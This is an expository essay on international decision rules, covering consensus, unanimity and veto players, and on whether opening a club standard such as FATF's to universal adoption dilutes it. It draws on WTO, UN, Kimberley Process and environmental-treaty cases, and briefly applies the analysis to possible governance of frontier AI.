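# Consensus Rules and the Dilution of Club Standards after Universal Adoption

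## Club standards, universal adoption and the ways bodies decide

International standards often start when a few governments that share a problem choose one another as partners and write a demanding rule, which they later ask other states to adopt. The rule in its original form is a club standard. Universal adoption means that all or nearly all states accept the rule or have it imposed on them. Rules against money laundering spread this way from a task force that a group of governments set up in 1989, and governments that worry about advanced artificial intelligence may one day try the same approach.

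A common objection is that opening a club's rule to every state weakens it. The founders could be strict because they had picked partners who wanted strictness. When every state takes part and decisions pass only if nobody objects, each newcomer can wait until the others remove whatever it dislikes. The states that care least about the problem lose least by waiting, so they win the concessions. Either the final text requires of everyone roughly what the most reluctant member meant to do anyway, or no text is agreed. The newcomers can also block later attempts to tighten the rule. Political scientists call the core of this prediction the law of the least ambitious program. The loss of content between the club version and the universal version is dilution, and a state that refuses to join an agreement the others would accept is a holdout.

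Diplomats are familiar with the complaint that consensus produces the "lowest common denominator" and that, where it is the only permitted method, any one participant can "hold the others to ransom". The secretariat of the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2007), recorded both criticisms in a note on procedure.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, illustrates the blocking half of the objection. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (2025) recounts how 126 members spent three years negotiating an agreement to ease the administration of foreign investment. In February 2024 they asked the WTO's ministers to add it to the organization's rulebook, where it would bind only the states that had joined it. India refused, and one refusal was enough to block it. Two years later the agreement had 131 backers, but India, by then the only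 opponent, blocked it again, according to Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (St. Martin News Network, June 2026).

Softening the agreement would probably not have won India's consent, so the case fits the objection less neatly than it first appears to. Usually, a holdout finds a standard too strict and lets it through once it is soft enough. Sauvant and Aggarwal call this agreement modest by design. According to Van den Bossche, India's stated grievances were that the talks had gone ahead without every member's approval and that older issues of interest to developing countries remained unsettled.

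### Why clubs want everyone in anyway

If wider membership carries this risk, a club might do better to stay small. Clubs have practical reasons not to.

A strict rule in some countries gives the business it targets a reason to move to others. The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), from the body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing (FATF), opens with a declaration in which ministers say that those who fund weapons of mass destruction exploit lax laws and weak oversight in some countries. Even if a bank regulator in a member state does everything right, the money can still pass through a neighboring jurisdiction. When a standard has this problem, the value of its depth (how much it demands of each state) depends partly on its breadth (how many states it covers).

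Clubs also want their standards to have legal force. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a club cannot by itself impose duties on outsiders. The UN General Assembly cannot do so either, because its resolutions are recommendations. The Security Council can make rules for every state when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace. According to a Chatham House briefing, the Council used this power in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. The operative paragraphs of the Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) open with a decision on what "all States shall" do. These rules became binding on every state through a vote of the 15-member Council, without a general round of consent.

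Advocates of consensus also connect legitimacy to compliance, arguing that states are more likely to carry out a rule if they had a say in it. Van den Bossche thinks a minority is unlikely to comply with a majority decision that goes against its vital interests. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations of the General Assembly, makes the same case for recommendations. Because states have no legal duty to follow these, it argues, agreement on the text is the best available means of getting states to act on it. This reasoning is strongest for such non-binding texts. It is weaker where a body can penalize a state for ignoring a rule, because the state then has a reason to comply whether or not it liked the procedure.

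### The decision rules

How much power a newcomer gains depends on the rule for taking decisions, and the names of these rules are easy to confuse.

A decision is taken by consensus when no member formally objects, so silence counts as consent. Unanimity, in the strict sense, needs every member's positive vote, so a single silent delegation defeats the proposal. Many governments will let a text pass that they would never vote for, and the United Nations' *Action Phase* gives this as a reason why supporters of a proposal try to avoid a vote. The UN uses "unanimity" more loosely. UNCITRAL's procedural note uses it for a vote with none against, even if some members abstain, and some of the commission's early reports use "unanimous" for decisions on which nobody voted. Anyone reading a record of "unanimous" adoption therefore has to check which of these happened.

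The number of votes a proposal needs depends as much on which members are counted as on the fraction required. The General Assembly counts only members "present and voting", which leaves out abstentions. Suppose all 193 members attend, 120 vote yes or no, and 73 abstain. A simple majority, meaning more than half, is then 61 votes, and two-thirds is 80. If the rule were two-thirds of all members, the same proposal would need 129 votes, and abstaining would have the same effect as voting against. The Assembly requires two-thirds for peace and security, the admission, suspension and expulsion of members, and the budget. It decides other matters by simple majority, including whether to add a subject to the two-thirds list.

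In the 15-member Security Council, a decision on substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains, although the Charter's reference to the permanent members' "concurring votes" seems to require all five to vote in favour. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* discusses Resolution 2504, which the Council adopted in 2020 with four of the five abstaining. The rule among the five is therefore close to consensus, since a permanent member can block a decision only by voting against it. The ten elected members have no veto, but any seven Council members can block a proposal by withholding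 their votes.

### What happens in the room

Under consensus, it is up to objectors to speak. The chair announces that the sponsors hope for adoption without a vote, continues with "If I hear no objection", pauses, and declares "It is so decided". The wording comes from the United Nations' *Procedural Roles of the Chairman*. The chair has usually learned beforehand whether someone will object, and much of the skill of the job is judging when to put the question.

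A delegation that dislikes the text has several options short of blocking it. It can explain its position before or after adoption, or enter a reservation in the record. At UNCITRAL's twentieth session, France let a draft convention on bills of exchange go forward by consensus but stated for the record that its shortcomings would discourage states from joining. A delegation can also announce that it is not taking part, and the chair then proceeds as if it were absent. Legal advice that UNCITRAL quotes treats any delegation that says nothing as having taken part. Under the WTO's definition of consensus, only an objection from a member present at the meeting counts, so an absent government is taken to consent. The same applies under Rule 42 of the Kimberley Process' *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003), which govern a scheme to keep conflict diamonds out of trade.

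The effect of an objection depends on whether the body can vote instead. In the General Assembly and its committees, any member can end a consensus by objecting or asking for a vote. The body must then hold a vote, which the objector may well lose. In a body with no provision for voting, an objection blocks the decision.

In March 2013 a UN conference whose rules required consensus failed to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty because Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. Days later the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions, as Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* relates. Moving the treaty to the General Assembly saved it but could not undo concessions that negotiators had already made while they needed every state's agreement.

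The possibility of a vote also changes behaviour when no vote takes place. According to the guide's *Action Phase*, a delegation that presses a minority view too far risks a vote that it will lose, after which the majority may drop the compromises it had offered. Other delegations that won some of those compromises would lose them too, so they press the holdout to give way. This pressure depends on delegations believing that a vote might happen. UNCITRAL agreed in 1968 to vote where consensus failed, but by 2007 it had held only one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna. The WTO's founding agreement also allows voting on most questions, though it requires consensus for additions to the rulebook like the one India blocked. Its members have almost never voted. Holdouts in both bodies are therefore stronger than the rules suggest.

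Some treaties require time for persuasion before a vote. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the conference of member states cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, the chair must delay the vote for 24 hours, try to build consensus during that time, and report back before it ends. If there is still no consensus, the conference decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

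Governments have reasons to favor consensus that are unrelated to weak standards. Developing countries pushed the UN away from routine voting. Roughly four in five General Assembly resolutions now pass by consensus. At the WTO, the African, Caribbean and Pacific states call consensus "non-negotiable" because it protects the smallest members. Some powerful states also prefer it, because in a vote they count no more than the smallest state. A proposal to adopt a new standard by majority vote is therefore likely to meet resistance from governments that do not object to the standard's content.

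### Whom a standard binds, who votes on it, and who judges breaches

A body can decide separately whether a state must follow a standard, whether it has a vote on what the standard contains, and whether it has a vote when someone breaks the rule. The objection leaves out these distinctions in going from "everyone joins" to "everyone has a veto". Legal force is also separate from voting. UN lawyers have advised that passing a decision by consensus makes it neither more nor less binding.

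The bodies whose records are relevant to the objection combine the answers in quite different ways. The table includes the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose statute (IAEA) gives most decisions to a Board of Governors. The outgoing board picks at least ten members of the new board for their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects 22 more.

| Body and subject | Whom the standard binds | Who votes on content | Who votes on breaches |
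|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, Resolution 1540: weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors | All states | The 15 Council members: nine votes and no veto | A committee of the same 15 receives states' reports and needs all of them to agree |
| Kimberley Process: conflict diamonds | Participating governments | All participants present, by consensus, with no vote to fall back on | The same plenary, by the same rule |
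| FATF: money laundering and terrorist financing | Members by commitment; all other countries by expectation and pressure | Members only, by consensus | Members only, by consensus |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States that have joined the treaty | All of them: consensus, then two-thirds of those voting (amendments to the treaty have their own procedure) | Chiefly a 41-member Executive Council, by two-thirds of all its members |
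| IAEA: nuclear safeguards | States that have accepted safeguards agreements | Board of Governors, by simple majority on most questions | The same board, by simple majority |
| UN General Assembly: resolutions | No state; they are recommendations | All 193 members, by majority or two-thirds, usually by consensus | Nobody |

Only the Kimberley Process fits the objection as it is usually stated, because any participant can block both a change to the rules and a finding against a rule-breaker. Rule 42 makes no exception for the participant whose conduct is under discussion. Most of the states that FATF and Security Council standards apply to have no vote on them. These states cannot dilute the standards by objecting in meetings, but they may still do so by complying badly or by persuading a member to object on their behalf. They also have an obvious complaint about fairness. Under the chemical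 weapons treaty, decisions on breaches need two-thirds of the council's 41 members, so 28 must vote in favour however many abstain, and a group of 14 can protect a state without voting against the decision.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no such body yet. A small number of developers in a few countries make these models. A rule for them might require developers to test each new model before release for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It might also require strong protection for the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy and run. Developers might have to report serious incidents, admit outside inspectors, and hold back any model that crossed an agreed threshold of danger. States would need laws and trained staff to enforce these duties.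 Most states have no frontier developer on their territory, so in a body where every state votes, most voters would be setting duties for companies outside their jurisdiction. The few states that host the developers would be pivotal parties because the rule could not work without them, so they would have a veto in practice whatever the voting rule. A threshold that picks out the most capable models one year may cover ordinary products the next, so whoever votes on the rule's content would have to do so often.

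## Working out what a consensus rule will do to a standard

The political scientist Arild Underdal set out the law of the least ambitious program in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace it to three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, governments choose their positions by weighing the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses. Underdal regarded these assumptions as useful simplifications.

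Underdal concluded that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". This holds only if governments judge a measure on its own merits, because arguments, payments or political pressure can change a reluctant government's position. In the 1980s the European Community negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants under a unanimity rule, and the United Kingdom was the least willing member. Other governments compensated the states that had sided with Britain, which left the British government isolated, and it made concessions.

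In 1998 Underdal added that only pivotal parties have a veto in practice. If an agreement can work without a state, the others can go ahead and leave it out. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force after the United States had repudiated it. (Coming into force is a low bar, and a treaty may clear it and still achieve much less without a large emitter.)

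A body's rules can also give a formal veto to a state that is not pivotal, as the WTO's rules gave India one over the investment agreement. Supporters can then take their text to another forum, but this does not help if the holdout is pivotal.

Underdal's assumption about the decision rule is the easiest to check. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures on environmental agreements from the International Regimes Database. Unanimity or consensus is the formal requirement in 47 percent of the entries, but states use one or the other in practice in 79 percent. Qualified majorities, such as two-thirds, account for 22 percent on paper but only 8 percent in practice. Someone who reads only the treaty text will therefore probably underestimate how often negotiators seek everyone's consent. The figures do not mean that four in five environmental treaties give every member a veto, because the entries describe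 parts of regimes, and one part can have several rules.

### What the least willing state will accept

A state may accept a stricter rule than it wants, so Underdal's conclusion allows stricter outcomes than the common objection predicts. Suppose three states must all consent to a rule, and their ideal levels of strictness are 2, 5 and 9. Each prefers the outcome closer to its ideal. If they fail to agree, the default outcome is no rule, which has a strictness of 0.

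The state at 2 compares each proposal with having no rule, which is 2 points from its ideal. It will accept a rule at 3, which is 1 point away, and refuse a rule at 5, which is 3 points away. Its limit is 4, where it gains nothing by agreeing. The other two states would accept anything below 10 and 18 respectively. Any proposal above 0 and below 4 can therefore pass, so the rule may be almost twice as strict as the least willing state would like.

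The table shows what happens with other members and other defaults.

| Members' ideals | Default outcome | Proposals that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 9 | No rule (0) | Above 0 and below 10 |
| 2, 5, 9 | No rule (0) | Above 0 and below 4 |
| 1, 2, 5, 9 | No rule (0) | Above 0 and below 2 |
| 2, 5, 6, 9 | No rule (0) | Above 0 and below 4 |
| 2, 5, 9 | Existing rule at 1 | Above 1 and below 3 |
| 2, 5, 9 | Existing rule at 5 | None |

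A founding club with ideals of 5 and 9 would probably settle somewhere between the two. If it admits the state with an ideal of 2 while the text is still open, the ceiling drops to 4, which is below both founders' ideals. This is the dilution the objection describes. Adding a member with an ideal of 1 halves the ceiling to 2.

A new member with an ideal of 6 changes nothing, because it would accept every proposal that the state at 2 would accept. Tsebelis (2000) generalizes this in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the existing policy can change. If a new veto player's position lies between those of the existing ones, they "absorb" it, and the set of possible changes stays the same. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to dilution. A club can admit fifty states without lowering the ceiling if none is less willing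 than the least willing founder, although a large intake will usually include at least one state that is less willing.

The single scale is a simplification. Hovi and Sprinz note that it can be hard to tell which of two programs is more ambitious when one covers more issues and the other imposes stricter rules. When a standard has several parts, a state may also accept more than it wants on one part in return for less on another, and that trade can't be shown on a single scale.

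### Who makes the proposal, and in what order

In the example, the possible outcomes lie between 0 and 4. If one state can make a single final offer, it can choose the point in that range that suits it best. The state at 9 would offer slightly less than 4, and the state at 2 would offer 2. The first standard is nearly twice as strict as the second, even though the members' preferences and the decision rule are the same in both cases.

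The order of votes can have a similar effect, as Hovi and Sprinz show with a two-state example. In the three-state case, if there are two drafts, at 2 and 3.5, the one voted on last wins. If the chair puts the draft at 3.5 first, the state at 2 blocks it, knowing that its preferred draft comes next and that the others would rather have a rule at 2 than no rule. If the chair puts the draft at 2 first, the state at 5 can block it, and the state at 2 then accepts 3.5 because the alternative is no rule.

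This reasoning assumes that governments know one another's preferences and that a rejected draft stays rejected. Diplomats often revive rejected drafts, so the order of votes probably matters less in a long negotiation than on the last day of a conference, when there is no time to revive one.

### When a rule already exists

If the three states already have a rule at 5, they cannot change it. The state at 2 blocks any increase, the state at 9 blocks any reduction, and the state at 5 blocks both. Consensus likewise preserves any other existing rule from 2 to 9, whether it is weak or strong.

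Hovi and Sprinz give several cases in which this helped the states that wanted more cooperation. At a conference on the European Union's treaties in 1996 and 1997, the British government proposed limits on the powers of the European Court of Justice. This was the least ambitious program, less ambitious even than leaving the treaties alone, and it failed because it needed unanimous support.

A similar shift occurred in the Security Council after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Any permanent member could have vetoed economic sanctions against Iraq, but once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could veto a decision to lift them. Control over the outcome shifted from the permanent member least in favor of sanctions to the one most in favor. Majority voting can have a milder version of this effect. The convention on trade in endangered species requires a two-thirds majority to ban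 all trade in a species and the same majority to lift the ban, so slightly more than a third of the votes can keep a ban in place.

Protecting the existing rule becomes a problem when circumstances change. Fritz Scharpf's *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) examines this problem by comparing West Germany's federal system with the European Community. In both, the central authority could act only with the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of member governments. Scharpf argues that economists who praised unanimity had assumed that members who failed to agree would remain free to act alone. That is true when states first consider a common policy. Once they have one and cannot easily leave, failure to agree leaves the policy in place for as long as one member prefers it to the alternatives on offer, even if it no longer serves its original purpose.

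The Community's farm policy was Scharpf's main European case. France wanted access to the German market, and West Germany wanted to keep its high food prices. They compromised by opening the market and setting minimum prices far above world levels, with a common fund obliged to buy whatever farmers could not sell. Farmers produced growing surpluses, and subsidies rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. West Germany was one of two large net contributors and had helped design the policy, but like the other members it had badly underestimated the cost. By the time the members understood this, the policy was in place and they could change it only by unanimous agreement.

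The 1984 reforms show how the trap can loosen. The Community was running out of money, and raising more also required unanimous consent. Britain and West Germany, the net contributors, could now press for savings because the old policy could not continue without new funds. The members agreed to limit milk production but kept the high prices. The episode suggests that designing a rule to expire or need regular funding shifts the advantage to members who want to change it, including, unfortunately, those who want to weaken it.

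The strictness example shows why such a trap can also hold a standard down. Suppose the danger grows and all three states come to want a rule 2 points stricter than before, so that their ideals are 4, 7 and 11 while the existing rule remains at 5. The state at 4 still prefers 5 to anything higher, so the rule stays at 5 even though every member wants a stricter rule than it used to. Someone who looked only for concessions in the original text would miss this freezing.

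The three theories therefore disagree less than they seem to. Underdal's law applies when states create a rule where none exists, and the least willing state has the advantage. Scharpf and Tsebelis deal with changes to an existing rule, where the advantage lies with whoever is content with that rule. Tsebelis adds that the range of possible changes shrinks as the veto players' positions move apart, and that replacing unanimity with a majority rule enlarges it. In 1987 the European Community's members agreed to decide many questions by qualified majority, and Tsebelis credits this change with the hundreds of laws that completed the single market within five years.

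A club that opens its standard to outsiders may face both situations at once. Suppose the founders already have a rule at 7, which is their default. For an outsider whose ideal is 2, the alternative to joining is no rule, or 0, which is closer to its ideal than 7 is. The club can protect its text by refusing to reopen it, but this outsider will then stay out unless the club offers it something or pressures it. If the outsider joins and changes require consensus, it cannot weaken the rule on its own, but it can stop the others from raising it.

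### Whether every state must do the same

The analysis so far assumes that every state must accept the same level of strictness. Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the supposed conflict between breadth and depth depends on this assumption.

Gilligan starts with an earlier model by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in which states vote on one policy for the whole group. If eleven states, ranked from most to least cooperative, all join and decide by majority, the policy settles at the sixth state's ideal. If only the five most cooperative join, it settles at the third state's ideal, which requires deeper cooperation. So even under majority rule, where no state has a veto, admitting less willing states can dilute the standard by changing who makes up the majority.

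Gilligan's own model lets each state have a different duty. One state proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a level for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining continues with a randomly chosen proposer. Once all accept, if a member cheats, the others stop cooperating for a period. The proposer therefore has to offer each state enough that it will both sign and comply.

In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each release 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would release 2, for a total of 6. If the four make a treaty without the fifth, their combined pollution falls to about 1.47, and the world total is 3.47 because the outsider still releases 2. If all five sign, the fifth cuts its pollution only to 1.34, but the other four cut theirs to a combined 0.84, and the world total falls to 2.18. The four are willing to do more despite the concession to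 the reluctant state, because its cut makes the treaty more valuable to them.

The proposer does better than the other states. If five identical states would each release 1 unit when left alone, the proposer cuts its release to about 0.49 and the others cut theirs to 0.25.

Gilligan acknowledges an important limit of the model. In the example, the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, enjoying cleaner surroundings at no cost, but it signs because its refusal would prevent any treaty in that round. Real treaties usually come into force without every relevant state, so a reluctant state can often stay out and still benefit.

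The result also matters more for some problems than for others. Pollution adds up, so a small cut by one country is still useful when others make large ones. Gilligan cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the Kyoto Protocol as treaties under which states had different levels. Separate levels are much less useful where an activity, such as money laundering, can move to the least regulated country. Such problems need a common minimum, which brings back the conflict between breadth and depth.

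### Trade rules as membership grew

There is little evidence on whether consensus bodies become less effective as they grow, partly because the depth of cooperation is hard to measure. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) looked for this effect in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the WTO. They measured depth by how much membership increased trade between members.

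They expected consensus to do harm in two ways. In negotiations, a member could block new rules against the practices governments had substituted for tariffs, such as other trade barriers and undervalued currencies. Under the GATT, a government that lost a dispute could also block the ruling. Under the WTO, a ruling stands unless all members reject it.

Their main data cover 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012, each recording one country's imports from another in one year. They used a gravity model, the standard statistical method for estimating how much two countries would trade. With it, they compared trade between two GATT or WTO members with trade between other pairs of countries, and tested whether the difference changed as membership grew. They controlled for lasting features of each pair, each country's circumstances as an importer and exporter in each year, and smaller trade agreements.

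When the GATT had ten members, it raised trade between them by about a fifth. By around 1964, when it had roughly 60 members, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The WTO's effect was greatest in 1995, when it had 98 members by the study's count. By 2005, when it had about 148, that effect was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The WTO result is more robust than the GATT result. Under a different estimation method, which keeps pairs of countries that traded nothing, the WTO's effect again declined, but the GATT showed no benefit at any size. In another dataset, with looser controls, the GATT's effect clearly declined but never disappeared.

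These results are consistent with the argument about consensus, but they cannot separate its effect from other causes. Every member faces the same membership count in a given year, and that count rises almost every year, so anything else that made membership less valuable over time would look much the same in the data. The study also has no comparable trade body that decided by majority. Finally, it measures trade rather than the text of the rules, which became more demanding through successive rounds of negotiation. A shrinking effect on trade therefore does not prove that new members removed content from the standard.

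Differences between members offer another explanation. *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly* (Subramanian and Wei 2007) estimates that the WTO has increased world trade by about 120 percent, but very unevenly across countries. A country's gain depends on what it does with its membership, which partners it negotiates with, and which products the talks cover. If later entrants negotiated less, the average effect could fall even if none of them blocked anything. Bearce and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons of different treaties at their creation, including one by Thomas Bernauer and colleagues, have found little sign that treaties with more members are shallower.

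The creation of the WTO fits poorly with a simple theory of consensus. The Uruguay Round, which produced it, ran from 1986 to 1994 and added agreements on services and intellectual property, although the many members taking part could in principle have blocked them. Bearce and colleagues rely on a 2002 article by Richard Steinberg, who attributed the conclusion of the talks to the "raw use of power" by the United States, together with the European Community. Every member could formally object, but a weaker member had to consider the consequences of doing so.

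Scharpf describes one source of such power in the European Community, the threat to leave. Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher each used it to win significant policy changes. The threat works best for a state that the others need and that could manage without them. It changes the default outcome, because the others must weigh a concession against losing an important member instead of against keeping the existing policy.

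Powerful states can also use consensus to weaken a body. Appointments to the WTO's appeals tribunal require consensus, so a seat stays empty if members disagree. The United States blocked appointments until, by December 2019, only one judge remained of the three needed to hear a case. Any other member had the same formal right to block them, so a prediction that considers only the most powerful members would be incomplete.

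### What to ask of any body

Someone preparing to take a standard to a universal body should first find out the default, which is what will be in force if a meeting ends without agreement. This could be nothing, the old rule, or a draft that stands unless members reject it. The default may differ between adopting the text, amending it and punishing a breach, so it is worth checking the procedure for each.

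The next step is to identify the most reluctant state among those the agreement cannot work without, and to estimate the strictest rule it would accept over that default. Its public position probably understates how strict a rule it would accept, since a state gains by appearing less willing than it is. The body's rules may give vetoes to other states too. For each of these, it matters whether supporters could adopt the standard elsewhere if that state refused, and whether it objects to the content or wants something unrelated.

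It also helps to find out who writes the first draft, who can amend it and who decides the order of business. A sponsor that can make a final offer under a deadline can hope for the strictest text the reluctant state will accept. If that state controls the draft, the outcome will probably be closer to what it wants.

Finally, consider whether every state needs the same duty. If the benefits add up across countries, setting different levels of duty may bring in reluctant states without reducing what the others do. If one weak jurisdiction can defeat the purpose, some parts of the standard have to be common to all, and the remaining questions are which parts those are and whether the rest could vary.

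## Telling whether a standard has been weakened

Once a universal body has adopted its version of a club's standard, anyone can check a claim of dilution. This involves comparing what the two texts require and estimating what would have happened if the standard had applied only within the club. The estimate is necessary because a softer rule that covers every state may achieve more than a strict rule that covers a few.

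### Comparing the texts

Six points capture most of what a standard can lose.

| Point | What to look for in both texts |
|---|---|
| Binding force | Whether states accept a legal duty or only a recommendation, and whether they can opt out of parts |
| Precision | Whether the text gives figures, dates and definitions, or leaves each state to decide what counts |
| Scope | Which activities, actors and states the rule covers, and what it exempts |
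| Monitoring | Who checks, how often, and whether a state can refuse |
| Consequences of breach | What happens to a state that breaks the rule, and who decides |
| Updating | Who can change the rule, by what vote, and how quickly |

The points can move in different directions, so it is better to record a gain or loss on each than to seek one overall verdict. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how far an arrangement resembles law by its obligation, its precision and its delegation, meaning the authority that states give a third party to interpret and apply the rules. Any of these can be high while the others are low. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly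 not binding. A rule's strictness is separate from all three, since a declaration without legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty. A club's political commitment may therefore lose half its substance as it becomes binding law.

How much a loss on one point matters also depends on the others. The European Economic Community's original competition rules were mostly vague, but its courts and institutions had the authority to interpret them and over time built up a detailed body of law. In a treaty without a court, each government would decide what the same wording meant.

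Penalties matter more as a rule gets stricter, because countries gain more by breaking it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A universal text that keeps the club's target but drops its penalties may therefore have lost much of its value.

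The rules on oil pollution from tankers show why the comparison should include all six points. From 1954 to 1978 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. A comparison of discharge limits alone would have missed this change.

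### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

A treaty with demanding text may still change little of what states do. Downs and his colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In their analogy, a school board member who counts wrong notes might conclude that school orchestras play just as well after a cut in rehearsals, when they have switched to easier pieces. High compliance with a treaty can likewise mean that the states chose easy terms. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number of launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent, much as both sides were planning.

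Similarly, a change that follows an agreement may not have been caused by it. Helm and Sprinz (1999) give the example of a protocol on sulphur emissions that European states signed in Helsinki in 1985. Eastern Europe's emissions fell sharply over the next decade, but so did its industrial output, so emissions might have fallen without the protocol. To separate the protocol's effect from that of the industrial decline, they interviewed several groups of policy experts about what they thought would have happened without the protocol, and averaged the answers.

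The political scientist Oran Young has objected that such estimates rest on experts' guesses and can leave out changes in technology and scientific understanding. In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal accept some of his criticisms but reply that every theory in political science leaves something out. The practical response is to use a range of estimates and check whether the conclusion changes across it.

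Testing a claim of dilution usually means estimating what would have happened if the club's rule had continued, rather than if there had been no rule. That estimate requires knowing how much of the activity the club covers, how well its members comply, and how much activity moves elsewhere to escape the rule.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose an activity causes 100 points of harm a year, 60 of them in the club's member states. The club's rule halves the harm in those states, so it removes 30 points. A universal rule that every state obeys needs to cut harm by only 30 percent to do as much good, considerably less than the club's 50 percent.

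If activity worth 10 points moves to non-members to avoid the rule, the club has 50 points left to halve and removes only 25.

Many states may sign a universal rule and not comply. If the rule requires a 40 percent cut but states obey it for only 70 percent of the activity, it removes 28 points. The club's rule removes 30 points if no activity moves and 25 if 10 points move. The two rules are equal when 4 points move, because the club then halves the remaining 56 points. A dispute over whether universal adoption did harm may therefore depend on whether more than 4 percent of the activity would have moved under the club's rule.

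The universal text is diluted in either case, since it requires a 40 percent cut instead of the club's 50, but it can still do more good than the original.

Club members do not always comply fully either. If they follow their own rule for 90 percent of their activity, the club removes 27 points even if no activity moves, which is less than the universal rule's 28. People who compare a club's written rule with a universal rule's results tend to forget to account for incomplete compliance within the club.

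Much also depends on whether the founders keep their stricter rule after the universal one takes effect. Suppose the 70 points where states obey consist of the founders' 60 and 10 elsewhere. If the founders continue to halve their harm, they remove 30 points and the newcomers remove 4, for a total of 34, which is more than either rule achieves alone. A clause that lets states go further than the universal minimum can therefore be worth more than making that minimum slightly stricter.

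These sums are a poor guide to problems such as money laundering, where one gap can defeat the purpose.

### A case for the objection

Downs and his co-authors cite the Mediterranean Plan, under which coastal states agreed to protect the sea from pollution, as a case in which consensus left an agreement with little substance. In their account, the negotiators reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and provided no way to enforce the minimal targets that remained. They call the result "an embarrassing failure" and report that pollution increased, dolphin hunting continued, and fishing crews widely ignored a limit on the length of drift nets.

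On the six-point comparison, this would be a serious loss of scope and of consequences for breach. The evidence that the loss caused the failure is weaker. The only source for the state of the sea is a *New Scientist* article, and the limit on drift nets was a European Union rule, so breaches of it are little evidence of how consensus affected the plan. The paper also identifies no stricter text that a smaller group had already adopted, which leaves no club version to compare with the plan.

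Frantzi's *Theoretical perspectives on international environmental regime effectiveness* finds that how effective the plan looks depends on the viewpoint. Frantzi draws on a distinction between the rules on paper, the behavior of states, and the condition of the environment. The Mediterranean could have become dirtier because the rules were empty, because governments ignored them, or because coastal populations and industry grew. Frantzi adds that it is almost impossible to keep long records of the pollutants entering a sea. The case supports the claim that consensus can produce a weak text, but it cannot show how much cleaner the water would have been under a stricter agreement among fewer states.

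Downs and his co-authors suggested that a group might gain by admitting only states that would rarely cheat, since it could then set and enforce deeper rules. But they wrote that they did not know whether governments really face a choice between depth and breadth.

### Which features keep states away

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested that choice in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), using 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every state. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, and the totals ranged from 1 to 180. They recorded which of several design features each treaty had, rather than giving it a single score for depth. Their statistical model controlled for how long each treaty had been open, its subject, and whether it dealt with a shared global resource.

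| Feature of the treaty | What the authors expected | Ratifications compared with treaties without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | Fewer | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Enforcement | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Dispute settlement | More | 29% more |
| Assistance to all members | More | 79% more |
| Assistance to developing countries | More | 648% more |
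| Its own secretariat | More | 34% fewer |
| Use of an existing secretariat | More | No clear difference |

Only the result for numerical targets clearly fits the simple trade-off. The negative result for secretariats may fit it too, if treaties that set up a new office tend to be more ambitious, but it is no longer significant when protocols are excluded. Gilligan had already used a model to suggest that the trade-off depends on giving every state the same duty. Depth also has several parts, and judging by these results, states do not seem to object to all of them equally. A club that removes monitoring to attract members may therefore not attract any more of them.

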